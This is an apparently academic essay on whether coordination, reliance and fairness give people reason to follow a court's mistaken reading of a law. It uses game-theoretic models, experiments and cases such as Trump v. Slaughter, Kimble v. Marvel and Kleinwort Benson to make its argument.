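The comparison suits rules that vary by degree. If the Court keeps adjusting how much waste counts as harmful, a filter built for the old limit may nearly meet the new one. The comparison suits rules about the form of notice much less well, because a change from paper to e-mail can't be made in small steps. Each change leaves some senders using a form that their recipients no longer watch for, so the disruption depends on how often the Court changes the rule.

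Courts also leave questions unsettled when they decline to hear cases. Alexander and Schauer report that in its 1998 term the Court gave full consideration to 94 cases and turned away 7,015 others. Sometimes judges agree about who wins but not about why, as in the British case over Prince Charles's letters. The decision settled what would happen to the letters, but someone with a different dispute under the same section could not tell which reading to plan around.

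Alexander and Schauer treat this as a criticism of the Court, not of their argument. They want clearer rules, fewer decisions without a majority opinion, and justices who care more about speaking with one voice than about making their own points. As Peabody notes, they had said in 1997 that judicial supremacy would hardly be justifiable if the Court's decisions tended to unsettle matters. That condition should apply to single rulings as well as to the Court's work as a whole. People can't coordinate around a ruling that is too vague to act on, even if the court is usually clear.

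Alexander and Schauer didn't want to forbid the Court from overruling its own precedents, because the justices would then have only one chance to get each question right. They also didn't want the justices to overrule every precedent they came to think mistaken, because that would give settlement too little weight. They tentatively preferred to let the Court overrule a precedent only if it was both mistaken and harmful, so a mistaken reading that did some good would stay.

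Alexander no longer quite accepts this. In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (2026), a memorial tribute to Schauer in the *Virginia Law Review*, he restates the 1997 argument at length and withdraws none of its main steps. He still describes officials' duty to follow the Court as weighty but not absolute, and he repeats an admission from 2000 that the question is partly empirical. But he reports that he became less comfortable than Schauer with enforcing mistaken readings on the ground that they are better than the correct ones. At some point he proposed that when the Court recognizes such a mistake, it should announce that it will keep to the misreading for a fixed number of years, to give legislatures time to amend the Constitution to match it.

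The proposal concerns what the justices should do about their own mistakes, so it mostly doesn't change other people's reasons for following a misreading. It might even help people coordinate. If a high court announced that paper notice would be compulsory for five more years and that the statute would apply as written after that, every firm would know when to move its clerk to the inbox, and would know that the other firms knew.

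### Whether another body could do the settling

Peabody grants that settlement is important but questions whether it requires a single interpreter, and whether that interpreter has to be the Court. Presidents and legislators have to interpret the Constitution to do their jobs. For instance, the president may summon Congress on "extraordinary Occasions" and so has to decide what counts as one. Peabody also cites research showing that Congress and the president resolved many constitutional questions in the country's early years, when the Court decided few such cases, without causing chaos.

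The power to dismiss officials is an example. The Constitution doesn't say who may fire the head of a government department. According to the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the First Congress debated the question in 1789 and decided that the president may do so alone. For 74 years, no act of Congress, presidential act or decision of the Court departed from that view. Joseph Story, a justice who wrote a leading commentary on the Constitution, doubted whether Congress had been right, but he noted that the public had acquiesced. That is how Alexander and Schauer want people to treat a reading they think mistaken, though here the reading came from a legislature.

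In reply, Alexander and Schauer list the Court's advantages. It follows precedent, while the political branches have no comparable practice, and questions reach it through fixed procedures. It has only nine members, who serve for life and are fairly well insulated from political pressure. Peabody thinks a single president or a well-organized party in Congress might do better at producing one consistent answer. Both sides say the question needs evidence that nobody has collected. Alexander and Schauer found almost no critics willing to say that lower courts or the states may ignore the Supreme Court, so most of the disagreement is about Congress and the president.

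Peabody also complains that Alexander and Schauer neglect other values, such as the flexibility to respond to a changing world. They answer that a society needs both stability and flexibility, and that law is the institution that should specialize in stability, just as a car's brakes are not designed to maximize its speed.

For a firm with a notice to send, which body the other firms are following, whether the high court or a trade association, matters much more than which would settle questions best. Peabody mentions the further possibility that stable arrangements sometimes develop without anyone in charge, as when firms come to use paper by custom. Step four of the argument is therefore too strong as a claim about coordination in general. People need a common reading, and a single interpreter is one way to get it, though probably the quickest once they have started to disagree.

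### When a reading is settled enough to follow

It isn't always clear whether a court has settled a question. Lawyers distinguish a court's holding, the ruling it needed to make to decide the case, from dicta, its other remarks. Suppose the court that required paper for ending a contract also said that a price could not be changed by e-mail. The case was not about prices, so later judges are free to disregard the remark.

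Hartnett holds that judgments bind and opinions don't, which would mean that even the reasoning behind a holding has no authority over people outside the case. Alexander and Schauer reply that a reason is always broader than the case it decides. If a court rules for a protester because people have a right to protest in public parks, it has also told the next protester, and every park keeper, what to expect. They would like the justices to use their opinions more deliberately as guidance.

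The distinction between holdings and dicta is only a rough guide to when coordination gives people a reason to follow a court. If the trade press reports the remark about prices and firms begin to print their price changes, a sender has the usual reason to do the same, which it would not have if nobody had noticed the remark. But a practice based on a remark is less secure than one based on a holding, because a later court can end it without overruling anything.

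Two appeal courts may also disagree when no higher court has chosen between them. Alexander and Schauer say that where many bodies interpret the law, there will be many interpretations of it, which they think is at odds with the rule of law. The harm depends a good deal on the subject. If the northern court requires paper and the southern court requires e-mail, two northern firms can still rely on paper, as drivers in Britain and France rely on opposite sides of the road. A northern firm writing to a southern one can send both. The disagreement does more harm when it concerns factories on a river that runs through both regions. If the northern court allows discharges that the southern court forbids, the southern factories may pay for filters and still have dirty water.

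### A precedent that people expect to fall

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for a cause listed in the statute, reasoning that the commission did not exercise executive power. In 1988 the justices acknowledged that the commission had exercised at least some executive power even in 1935. In 2010 and 2020 they refused to extend the precedent to new situations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the justices had also questioned in dicta whether the precedent had stood the test of time. Those remarks were not binding, but they were good evidence of what the Court might do next.

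In March 2025 President Trump fired two of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of the listed causes. Slaughter sued, and the trial court ruled for her because it considered itself bound by the 1935 precedent. On September 2 a divided appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, saying that the government had no prospect of success on appeal because the precedent had settled the issue. Twenty days later the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025). On June 29, 2026 it ruled for the president, six to three, and overruled what was left of the precedent.

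The precedent is therefore no longer law, but the limits of the new rule are unsettled because the majority declined to define the bounds of executive power. The majority mentioned the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a possible exception. The title of the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* indicates that the president did not win the same power over the bank's leadership.

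The lower courts behaved as Alexander and Schauer recommend. They applied a reading that the Supreme Court had been undermining for decades, and left the decision to abandon it to that Court. This kept the decision with a single court, but it didn't produce much certainty, because people disagreed about how far the precedent reached. The majority in 2026 listed five competing views of its reach, ranging from every agency run by a board to only agencies just like the commission of 1935.

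In October 2025, the 1935 precedent still bound trial judges, but for people outside the courts it had become a poor guide to who would sit on the commission. Under the precedent, Slaughter could not be removed without cause, yet the justices had just suspended the order protecting her. A company with a case before the commission would have been wise to prepare for a commission without her.

In the paper-notice example, the prediction could differ from the precedent in the other direction. Suppose every commercial lawyer expects the high court to abandon the paper rule next year, but the supplier's clerk still reads only the post. A firm that wants to end a contract today should send a paper notice, but it shouldn't make long-term commitments that depend on the rule. It should also check whether the clerk still reads only the post, because suppliers that expect the change may start reading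 e-mail before the court rules, ending the practice while the precedent is still in force.

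## How much accuracy coordination can outweigh

The case for printing a notice is weaker if four suppliers in ten have already switched to e-mail, or if an unread notice does little harm. It also depends on how much the firm gains by acting on what the statute really means. A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how these quantities trade off.

### Two readings, one of them right

Suppose a statute has two possible readings, the court's and the reader's own, and exactly one is right. Let *p* be the chance that the reader's own reading is right. *p* should account for the judges' disagreement with the reader, so for a poor reader it will often be below one half. Let *v* be the value of acting on the right reading, including any advantages that the legislature's rule has over the court's. A share *q* of other people act on the court's reading, and the rest act on the reader's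 own. The reader must deal with one of these people, and loses *c* if the two act on different readings.

| | Expected gain from accuracy | Expected loss from a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **Act on own reading** | pv | qc |
| **Act on the court's reading** | (1 − p)v | (1 − q)c |

The reader does better by following the court when (1 − p)v − (1 − q)c is greater than pv − qc, which simplifies to:

(2q − 1)c > (2p − 1)v

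The left side is the reader's gain in coordination from following the court, and the right side is the loss in accuracy. Take a reader who is 90 percent sure, with v = 10 and c = 20. If 95 percent of others follow the court, the left side is 18 and the right side is 8, so the reader should follow it. If only 60 percent do, the left side falls to 4, and the reader should not follow it.

If the reader is certain (p = 1), the right side rises only to 10, still well below 18, because accuracy can never count for more than v. With these stakes, a reader who is 90 percent sure should follow the court if more than 70 percent of others do, and a reader who is certain should follow it if more than 75 percent do. Coordination can never count for more than c, so if the loss from a mismatch were 8 instead of 20, the certain reader should depart from the ruling even if everyone else followed it.

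A reader who doesn't know q can use a best estimate. Someone who thinks the share of suppliers who watch for paper is equally likely to be 95 percent or 45 percent should decide as if it were 70 percent. The reader may need to update the estimate often, because q can change quickly, for instance if many AI agents adopt the same reading at once.

The model leaves out the option of complying with both readings. If a second copy of the notice costs very little, a firm should send one by each route, and then it doesn't need to work out which reading of the statute is correct. Accuracy and coordination conflict only when one act rules out the other, as when a land register accepts a single entry. A register also makes c larger, because lenders, insurers and later buyers may all consult that entry.

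The inequality also covers only one reader's choice. If the reader is right and everyone has the same stakes, each would gain 10 if they all switched together, although nobody would gain by switching alone. So a firm can have good reason to follow a mistaken ruling even when the court has good reason to correct it.

### Readings that differ by degree

Many legal questions have more than two possible answers. If a statute requires notice a "reasonable" time before a contract ends, for example, each firm has to choose a number of days. Morris and Shin analyzed choices of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), though they were thinking of central banks and financial markets.

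In their model, each person wants to pick a number close to the right one and also close to what other people pick. The weight on matching others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal of the right number, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both contain random errors. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal tends to be closer to the truth. If a is the precision of the public signal and b that of each private signal, people who all respond sensibly to one another will give the public signal a weight of

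a / (a + b(1 − r))

and put the rest of the weight on their own signal.

For a court, the public signal is its ruling and the private signal is a firm's own reading of the law. Suppose the firm's reading is four times as precise as the ruling, with a = 1 and b = 4. The court has said 40 days, and the firm reads the statute as saying 60. The last column extends the model to the case where one firm knows that 60 is right and all the others remain unsure.

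| Value of matching (r) | Weight on the ruling | Unsure firm chooses | Certain firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 56 days | 60 days |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 53.3 days | 56.7 days |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 45.7 days | 47.1 days |

Firms give the ruling only the weight its precision warrants when matching doesn't matter, but more than two-thirds of the weight when matching matters a great deal, even though it is much the poorer guide to the statute. The certain firm chooses a number of days close to the other firms' average because it knows that average will be 45.7 days and wants to be near it.

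Firms give the ruling extra weight because each is also guessing what the others will guess. To best estimate the right number, a firm gives the ruling a weight of 0.20. To estimate the average firm's estimate, it gives the ruling 0.36, because every other firm has seen the ruling and none has seen this firm's private study. The weight rises to 0.49 when the firm estimates what the average firm expects the average estimate to be. The more a firm cares about matching the others, the more these later estimates affect its choice.

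Morris and Shin warned that a poor public signal can do harm in this way. They assumed that matching has no value for the group, because whoever guesses the others' choices better gains only what someone else loses. The group then benefits only from accuracy. In the example with r = 0.9, the average squared error is 0.53 with the public signal and would be 0.25 without it. People "overreact" to the signal, even though each behaves rationally. Better private information, by contrast, always helps the group in this model.

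Many people took the article as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model mostly supports saying more. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if r is above one half and the signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private firm. A public signal at least as precise as each private one is always better than none.

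In *Social Value of Public Information*, their reply to this comment, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions. But they pointed out that a public signal is better than none only if its precision exceeds b(2r − 1), which can be a demanding test when r is close to 1. In the example, this threshold is 3.2. Small improvements to a ruling with a precision of 1 therefore help, but the group would be more accurate with no ruling at all. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, later found that the original warning becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also intervenes directly in the economy.

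For most people the court is a better guide to a statute than their own reading, so the warning would rarely apply to them. It would apply more often to a community of excellent readers with a mediocre court. Even then, it holds only if matching is worthless to the group, which is false of notice periods. If one firm plans for 40 days and another for 60, deliveries go to an empty warehouse, and nobody gains what the two firms lose. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions about public information are different in models that count the spread of people's choices as a loss.

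The account of how people weight the ruling applies to law better than the warning does. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found that, in a broad class of models, people respond more strongly to public information when each gains by acting as the others do.

Some side effects also carry over. Morris and Shin noted that people who give their own information little weight have little reason to acquire it. If every firm follows the court, few will hire a lawyer to reread the statute, and the overlooked definition may remain unnoticed. Morris and colleagues add that a central bank that looks to the market for guidance may find beliefs that the bank itself shaped. Similarly, a judge who consults commercial practice to learn what "in writing" means could find firms using paper only because an earlier judge told them to.

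If judges and company lawyers all learned the same mistake at law school, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In an example by Morris and colleagues, a public signal that shares an error with people's private signals can serve them worse than a less precise public signal whose error is independent of those signals.

### Punishing wrongs together

In the examples so far, a mismatch does harm because someone misses a message or plans for the wrong date. It can also do harm when people need one another's help to punish wrongdoers. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, asked how a community can enforce rules without police, as people apparently did in medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California.

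The model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can save money by delivering something other than what it promised. A buyer who feels cheated can refuse to buy in the next period. Suppose the price is 10, proper delivery costs the seller 5.5, and the seller values the next period's profit at 90 percent of today's. Cheating saves the seller 5.5. Losing one sale in the next period costs it about 4, which is too little to deter cheating, but losing two costs about 8. Deterrence therefore requires both buyers to boycott, including the one who got what it ordered.

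The two buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A delivery three days late may ruin a buyer whose factory keeps no stock, while the other would hardly notice. Neither knows the other's business well enough to predict what it will complain about. They need what Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic, an institution everyone can consult that classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Their examples include village elders, the English common law and the U.S. Supreme Court.

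A buyer who has suffered no wrong joins the boycott to keep the arrangement going. If the buyer stayed out, the other buyer would conclude that the common classification no longer suited the first, and would stop boycotting too. The seller could then cheat both of them. So each buyer will accept some classifications it disagrees with, as long as the institution's classifications match its own often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile.

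Patient people can do better with a very inaccurate court than with none. Suppose the good is worth 15 to each buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in one period out of five. By the formulas in Hadfield and Weingast's paper, the second buyer gains by joining a boycott if the institution condemns more than about 7 percent of the deliveries that this buyer considers wrongful. The first buyer has to start the boycott alone, so the threshold rises to about 31 percent if that buyer sees only an even chance that the other will join. However, this calculation counts only the wrongs that the institution misses. Hadfield and Weingast set aside the opposite error, in which the institution condemns a seller who did what the buyer expected and so exposes the seller to a mistaken boycott.

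On their argument, acting on one's own reading also has a drawback that the two-reading model leaves out. Suppose a careful buyer correctly sees that the arbiter has misclassified a delivery, and so refuses to boycott. To the other buyer, this looks just like giving up on the arrangement. If it happens often, nobody can tell who disagrees with a ruling and who has abandoned the arrangement. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that such arrangements can survive only a limited amount of ambiguity, and they offer this as a reason why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court. A buyer who can explain its refusal publicly may avoid some of the damage, but then the others have to judge the explanation.

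This mechanism doesn't ensure that the common classification is just. If two buyers are enough to deter the seller, the rules need to satisfy only those two. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if the two belong to an elite and a third buyer is a peasant, the rules could leave the peasant without protection. The mechanism also doesn't determine which classification will take hold. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017) generalizes this criticism, arguing that game theory can show that legal order is compatible with self-interest but can't predict what form that order will take.

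### Experiments on following an announcement

These arguments assume that people treat a public announcement as a guide to what others will do, even when it contains no other information. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) tested this with 103 students, eight of whom only made announcements. The others played about nine rounds of a game for real money, each against a different anonymous opponent. In each round, both players chose between an aggressive move and a passive one. An aggressive player won $2 against a passive player, who got nothing. Two passive players won $1 each, and two aggressive players lost $1 each.

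Some groups played without any announcement. In other groups, before each round, a spinner or a fellow student pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player is aggressive and the other passive. The instructions allowed everyone to ignore the announcement.

| Source of the announcement | Moves that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (moves that would have matched) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen at random | 74% |
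| Leader chosen by a quiz on politics | 76% |

The spinner is the most relevant case for a mistaken ruling, because everyone could see that it had no insight into anything. People followed it more often than chance would explain, even when that meant taking the losing side. They had reason to follow it, because two players who both do so win $1 on average, compared with an expected 50 cents for two who each choose at random. The leaders had no more insight than the spinner, since the experimenters secretly told them what to announce. Choosing leaders by a politics quiz rather than at random made no detectable difference, although such a quiz is a weak test of whether expertise matters.

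A spinner is still very different from a court. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008), 361 adults imagined a dispute over a cat. The participant had adopted the cat, someone had stolen it, and a stranger called Morgan had then bought it in good faith. The participant and Morgan each had to insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing what the other would do. Some participants read that no court had ever decided such a case. Others read that an old court case made Morgan the owner, but that a lawsuit would cost too much and the police and courts would do nothing.

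In one version, the cat might be destroyed if both people insisted, so each had a strong reason to avoid a clash. The old case reduced the share of participants who insisted from 44 to 27 percent. In the other version, the cat would go to a good home far away, and insisting was the better choice whatever Morgan did. The share who insisted barely changed, from 66 to 64 percent. This is what we would expect if the case worked by helping people predict what Morgan would do. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

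Given the payoffs in the dangerous version, a participant should give in only if Morgan is more than 60 percent likely to insist. The old case could plausibly raise that estimate above 60 percent, since it favored Morgan and both of them knew it. But 97 participants said they chose according to what was deserved, and they paid almost no attention to the law or the danger to the cat. Where people feel strongly that they are in the right, q may stay well below 100 percent even after a clear ruling.

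A second experiment, with 92 law students, concerned a contract whose parties still had to agree on what a breach would cost. The law supplied a default rule that they were free to replace. McAdams and Nadler report that this rule also helped people coordinate.

Neither study tested a ruling that both sides knew to be a misreading, or one that pointed to an outcome both disliked. The spinner results show that people will follow an uninformative signal, but they might resent a wrong one more than a random one. Nadler (2017) argues that group identity shapes people's motives to comply, so people who see the court as theirs might respond differently to the same ruling than people who don't.

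### Sorting legal questions by the cost of a mismatch

The two-reading model's answers vary greatly with the legal question. Many laws coordinate nothing, as Raz pointed out, and for those c is zero. McAdams finds coordination problems in traffic regulation, standard-setting, property norms and constitutional law, but each of these fields also contains questions on which nobody needs to match anyone else, so we can't infer the size of c from the field alone.

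| Question the court has misread | Cost of departing alone | Value of the right reading | Coordination's case for following the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to format a filing or a notice | High, since the recipient may never see it | Low | Very strong |
| Which of two entries in a register gives title to land | High, since lenders and buyers use the register | High for the rival owners | Strong for strangers, weaker for the rivals |
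| Whether a fishing limit applies to days at sea or to the size of the catch | Moderate, since neighbors may see a cheat | Moderate | Depends on how many boats follow the ruling |
| When one prisoner's sentence ends | Low | Very high | Very weak |

At the top of the table, coordination outweighs accuracy almost automatically. If the right format is worth 1 and a rejected filing loses 100, even a reader who is certain the court is wrong should follow it once 51 percent of clerks do. Arguing about the statute is hardly worth the time, except before a body that can change the rule for everyone at once.

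Land registers are harder because the people involved have different stakes. A bank that lends against the land mostly needs to know which entry other banks will accept, but the rightful owner may lose a farm if the court's misreading stands. Coordination matters more than accuracy to the bank, and the reverse may be true for the owner, so the bank can have good reason to follow a ruling that the owner has good reason to fight.

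The fishing example adapts one from McAdams and Nadler, who describe a bay whose residents could prevent overfishing in several ways. Suppose the statute limits the catch and the court reads it as limiting days at sea. One boat that keeps to the catch limit but stays out longer than the court allows has little effect on the fish. As with the buyer who refuses to boycott, the harm comes mainly from what others infer. The neighbors count days, and if they decide that the owner is cheating, they may stop keeping to the court's limit themselves.

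Finally, suppose a statute takes 90 days off the sentence of any prisoner who completes certain work, and a court has wrongly excluded kitchen work. Few people's plans depend on whether a particular cook goes home 90 days earlier. Let c be 20, for rearranged transport and paperwork, and let v be 1,000. Even if every other official follows the court, the left side of the inequality is only 20. The right side is 800 for a prison governor who is 90 percent sure of the correct reading, and still 40 for one who is 52 percent sure.

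It doesn't follow that the governor should unlock the door. Alexander and Schauer would say that officials need to obey courts so that disputes end. This reason concerns the whole system, not the plans disrupted by one release. The model also assumes that the reader can secure v alone. If the police would arrest the cook again the next morning, the governor can't give the cook 90 days of freedom by acting on the right reading. Other people's conduct then makes the right outcome harder to reach, but the extra 90 days in prison are no less wrong.

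Officials can coordinate very well on a wrong of this kind. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) argue in *Laws and Authority* that a law's words change what happens to people only by changing what other people do, so a society can act as if its law were different from what it is. In their example, the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans during the Second World War and took their property without the due process that the Constitution guaranteed. The courts, including the Supreme Court, behaved as though the law allowed it. Each official's conduct fitted with everyone else's, so q was close to 1, and any official who refused would have been at odds with the rest. The misreading harmed the people in the camps, and they gained nothing from the coordination. If c counts the officials' convenience and v leaves out the prisoners' liberty, the inequality will favor following almost any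 settled reading.

One case can involve both ends of the table. The cook's lawyer should file the petition on paper if the court's clerk accepts only paper, and should argue in it that the court has misread the statute on release.

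## What is owed to people who relied on a settled reading

People relying on a court's reading of a statute may sign leases, hire staff and turn down offers before anyone notices that the reading is mistaken. Some of them will lose money if others stop following it. Their losses may give others a reason to keep following it, even when nobody needs it to predict what anyone else will do.

### Predictions and losses

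Coordination concerns fitting your conduct to what other people will do, while reliance concerns losses to people who have already acted. Either can occur without the other, but they usually occur together, since a supplier that has bought a letter-opening machine will probably go on reading its post.

Suppose the high court announced the paper ruling this morning. A supplier has not yet spent anything or changed any plans because of it, and its clerk could watch the post or the inbox tomorrow just as easily. The clerk will probably watch the post, because the ruling is in all the newspapers, so a customer who wants to end a contract tomorrow has a reason to print the notice. But if every firm switched to e-mail overnight, nobody would lose anything, because nobody has relied on the ruling yet.

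Now suppose the ruling is ten years old, and a customer e-mailed a cancellation notice in March. The supplier read it within the hour, but its lawyer advised that the notice was void under the ruling. So the supplier kept 40 tons of flour for the customer and turned away another buyer. In June the customer refuses to pay, arguing correctly that the statute allowed e-mail. The two firms will never deal with each other again, and each knows what the other did, so they have nothing left to coordinate. But the supplier turned away a buyer because it expected the court's reading to hold, and it will bear the loss if the customer can now rely on the correct reading.

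Reliance can also outlast the practice that produced it. If every firm moved to e-mail in May, a notice sent in June should go by e-mail, but the supplier has still lost its other buyer. Reliance tends to grow with time, unlike the need to coordinate. Once nearly all recipients watch for paper, a sender has about as much reason to use it in the second year as in the twentieth, but by the twentieth some firms may have built warehouses for their paper files.

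### Who led them to rely

Varsava (2023), in *Precedent, Reliance, and Dobbs*, argues that courts have a special responsibility for reliance because they cause it. Judges follow precedent and repeatedly say in public that they will continue to. People plan accordingly, and a court that then overturns a precedent may cause what the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks called unfair surprise. Varsava bases this argument on Raz's idea that respecting people's dignity includes respecting their ability to plan their future, which requires fairly stable law.

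Varsava separates reliance costs from the ordinary costs of a policy. If a court rules for a factory and the air gets dirtier, people who breathe it suffer an ordinary policy cost. If an earlier decision had given them a right to clean air and the court now takes that right away, they suffer a reliance cost. The air may be equally dirty in both cases, but in the second the court encouraged people to count on the right and then removed it, so they can also complain of unfairness.

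This explains what a court owes better than what one firm owes another. The customer never told the supplier to hold the flour, and had said in March that it was leaving. The supplier can fairly complain about the judges who overlooked the statute's definition, and about a high court that now corrects their mistake at the supplier's expense, but the customer did nothing to encourage the supplier's reliance.

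A customer that helped to create the expectation is in a different position. Suppose it sent every notice on paper for ten years, and once rejected an e-mail from this same supplier because of the ruling. It thereby encouraged the supplier to expect that both of them would keep to paper. If it then switches without warning, it disappoints an expectation from which it has benefited.

### A reason like any other

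People can have a reason to avoid harming those who relied on a ruling even if they did nothing to encourage that reliance. Hurd discusses such reasons while arguing that consent can't explain why people should obey the law. She treats a promise as a prediction of what the promisor will do. If others act on the prediction and would suffer if it turned out false, their reliance gives the promisor a new reason to do as promised. But she thinks this reason must be weighed with all the others and can be outweighed. On her view, people who said they would abide by majority votes should break a law if the case against complying outweighs the harm to those who counted on them.

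The same account applies to a court's ruling. Suppose the supplier lost 6,000 by turning away the other buyer, and the customer could take the flour and resell it at a loss of 2,000. If nothing else is at stake, the customer has good reason to take it, however badly the judges read the statute. If taking the flour would instead cost the customer 20,000, the customer has good reason to refuse.

Hurd insists that this kind of reason is not content-independent, because it depends on what people stand to lose. The ruling explains why the supplier kept the flour, but the customer's reason for taking it is the supplier's loss. If the supplier had found another buyer at the same price, the customer would no longer have that reason, even though the ruling would be the same. Her account also makes Varsava's distinction hard to support. A loss of 6,000 is the same size whether the supplier trusted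 a high court or a rumor, so if relying on a court deserves more protection, something other than the loss must justify it.

### Whether fairness asks for more

Finnis would look to fairness for a further reason to obey, which is why he thinks the farmer by the river should obey a law the farmer considers a mistake. Hurd criticizes arguments of this type. H.L.A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls had held that people who willingly benefit from others' obedience to rules owe obedience in return. In a democracy, this would mean that voters on the losing side should comply because others comply when they win. Hurd answers that many citizens never take part in politics, and so haven't accepted this benefit. She also doubts that getting your way is worth anything in itself, since you gain nothing when other people obey a bad law you voted for.

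Her second answer weakens one of the farmer's reasons, the expectation that others will obey when the farmer's side wins, but it weakens the others much less. The farmer's barn is standing partly because the neighbors obey the law against arson, and that is a benefit whether or not the farmer has ever voted. Finnis also thinks a fair way of sharing burdens is good in itself, so he would reject Hurd's assumption that it matters only for its results.

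Fairness could support following a mistaken reading where reliance does not. Suppose a statute bans harmful chemicals from a river, and a court mistakenly reads it as banning hot water too. Ten mills buy cooling towers. An eleventh reads the statute correctly and pours its hot water into the river, but its machines run better because the other mills paid to keep the water cool. Even if the ten lose no business to it, they can complain that it benefits from their spending and contributes nothing. Hurd's account of reliance does not cover this complaint, because nobody has suffered a loss.

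So fairness can apply where a reason based on losses doesn't. But Finnis allows weightier obligations to override fairness too, and it is a weaker reason for following a misreading than for following a statute, because the eleventh mill's owner can say that the community's legislature never asked anyone to cool the river.

Gratitude is an even weaker reason to think we owe something to people who relied on a settled reading. Hurd, following the philosopher John Simmons, thinks we owe gratitude only to people who made a special effort for us, and not to those who benefit us while pursuing their own affairs. Firms print notices because they want them read, so on this view we don't owe them gratitude for doing so.

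### How courts weigh reliance against correctness

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that in most matters it is more important for a rule to be settled than to be "settled right." Kozel (2013), in *Precedent and Reliance*, calls this the classic explanation of why even dubious precedents may deserve respect. But Brandeis made an exception for mistakes about the Constitution, which legislatures can hardly ever correct. He was dissenting in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* because he wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to abandon a precedent about taxes on oil income, and the Court overruled *Burnet* six years later.

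The Court gave reliance great weight in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015). Stephen Kimble had patented a toy glove that shot foam string like Spider-Man's web. To settle a lawsuit, Marvel bought the patent for a lump sum and 3 percent of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew that in 1964 the Court had read the patent laws as forbidding royalties for use after a patent expires. Marvel later discovered the precedent and asked a court to declare that it could stop paying once the patent expired. Kimble argued that the precedent rested on bad economics. The majority kept it, saying that respect for precedent means sticking to some wrong decisions, which Congress is free to correct.

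Marvel had not relied on the old rule when it made the deal, and Kimble had planned on royalties that the rule forbade. The majority was concerned about other firms that might have written their licenses with the precedent in mind. It admitted that it did not know how many had, but thought a reasonable possibility was enough to count in the precedent's favor. So a court may protect reliance that nobody has proved, even when doing so harms someone who relied on the opposite.

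Judges also disagree about which kinds of reliance count. *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation* (2023) says this question has been central to the Court's most controversial recent decisions. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court declined to overrule *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognized a right to abortion, partly because people had organized their lives around it. The justices spoke of a "promise of constancy," but Kozel notes that they confined it to exceptional national controversies and said it would lapse if people's understanding of the issue changed fundamentally.

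*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) overruled *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. As Varsava explains, the majority counted only concrete reliance, of the kind people place in property and contract rules, and found none. She thinks it overlooked some concrete interests and should have counted others that it called intangible. In her view, people also rely on precedents when they form an understanding of their society and their place in it. A judge can estimate what firms have spent on licenses more easily than how a right has shaped people's lives, which is a reason for caution about intangible reliance but doesn't show that the less measurable losses are smaller.

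Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must use their own best judgment instead. It saw little reliance worth protecting in the old method, because agencies could keep changing their readings. But it left in place earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, and said that a court's use of the old method was not by itself a good enough reason to overrule them. Some of those holdings probably don't rest on the best reading of the statute, but firms that built plants around them can continue to rely on them, at least until someone offers a better reason to reopen them.

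### Getting the money back

English law gave a settled view much less protection in *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council* (1998). During the 1980s, banks and local councils entered into interest-rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest on an imaginary loan and the other pays a variable rate. Bankers and lawyers generally thought that councils could lawfully do this. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that they could not, which made the contracts void. Kleinwort Benson, a bank, sued Lincoln and three other councils to recover what it had paid them. Some of its claims were more than six years old, so they were too late unless the bank could show that it had paid by mistake.

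The Lords abolished an old rule against recovering money paid under a mistake about the law. By three votes to two, they also refused to bar recovery of payments that followed a settled view of the law. Lord Goff, in the majority, reasoned that a court's ruling on the law applies to past events as well as future ones, so the bank had been mistaken when it paid. The two dissenters argued that people who act on the law as everyone understands it at the time have not made a mistake.

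No court had held that councils could make swaps, so the settled view was held by a profession and was not an official reading. But the majority's reasoning seems to cover payments made under a court decision that a higher court later overturns. Both the bank and the councils had acted on the settled view, the bank by paying and the councils by treating the money as theirs, so reliance alone couldn't determine who should bear the loss.

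English law protects a recipient who has changed position in good faith. If a council received £100,000 and spent £30,000 of it on a playground it would not otherwise have built, it could resist repaying the £30,000. The council must prove a particular loss to use this defense, whereas the majority in *Kimble* protected people who might have relied on the old rule.

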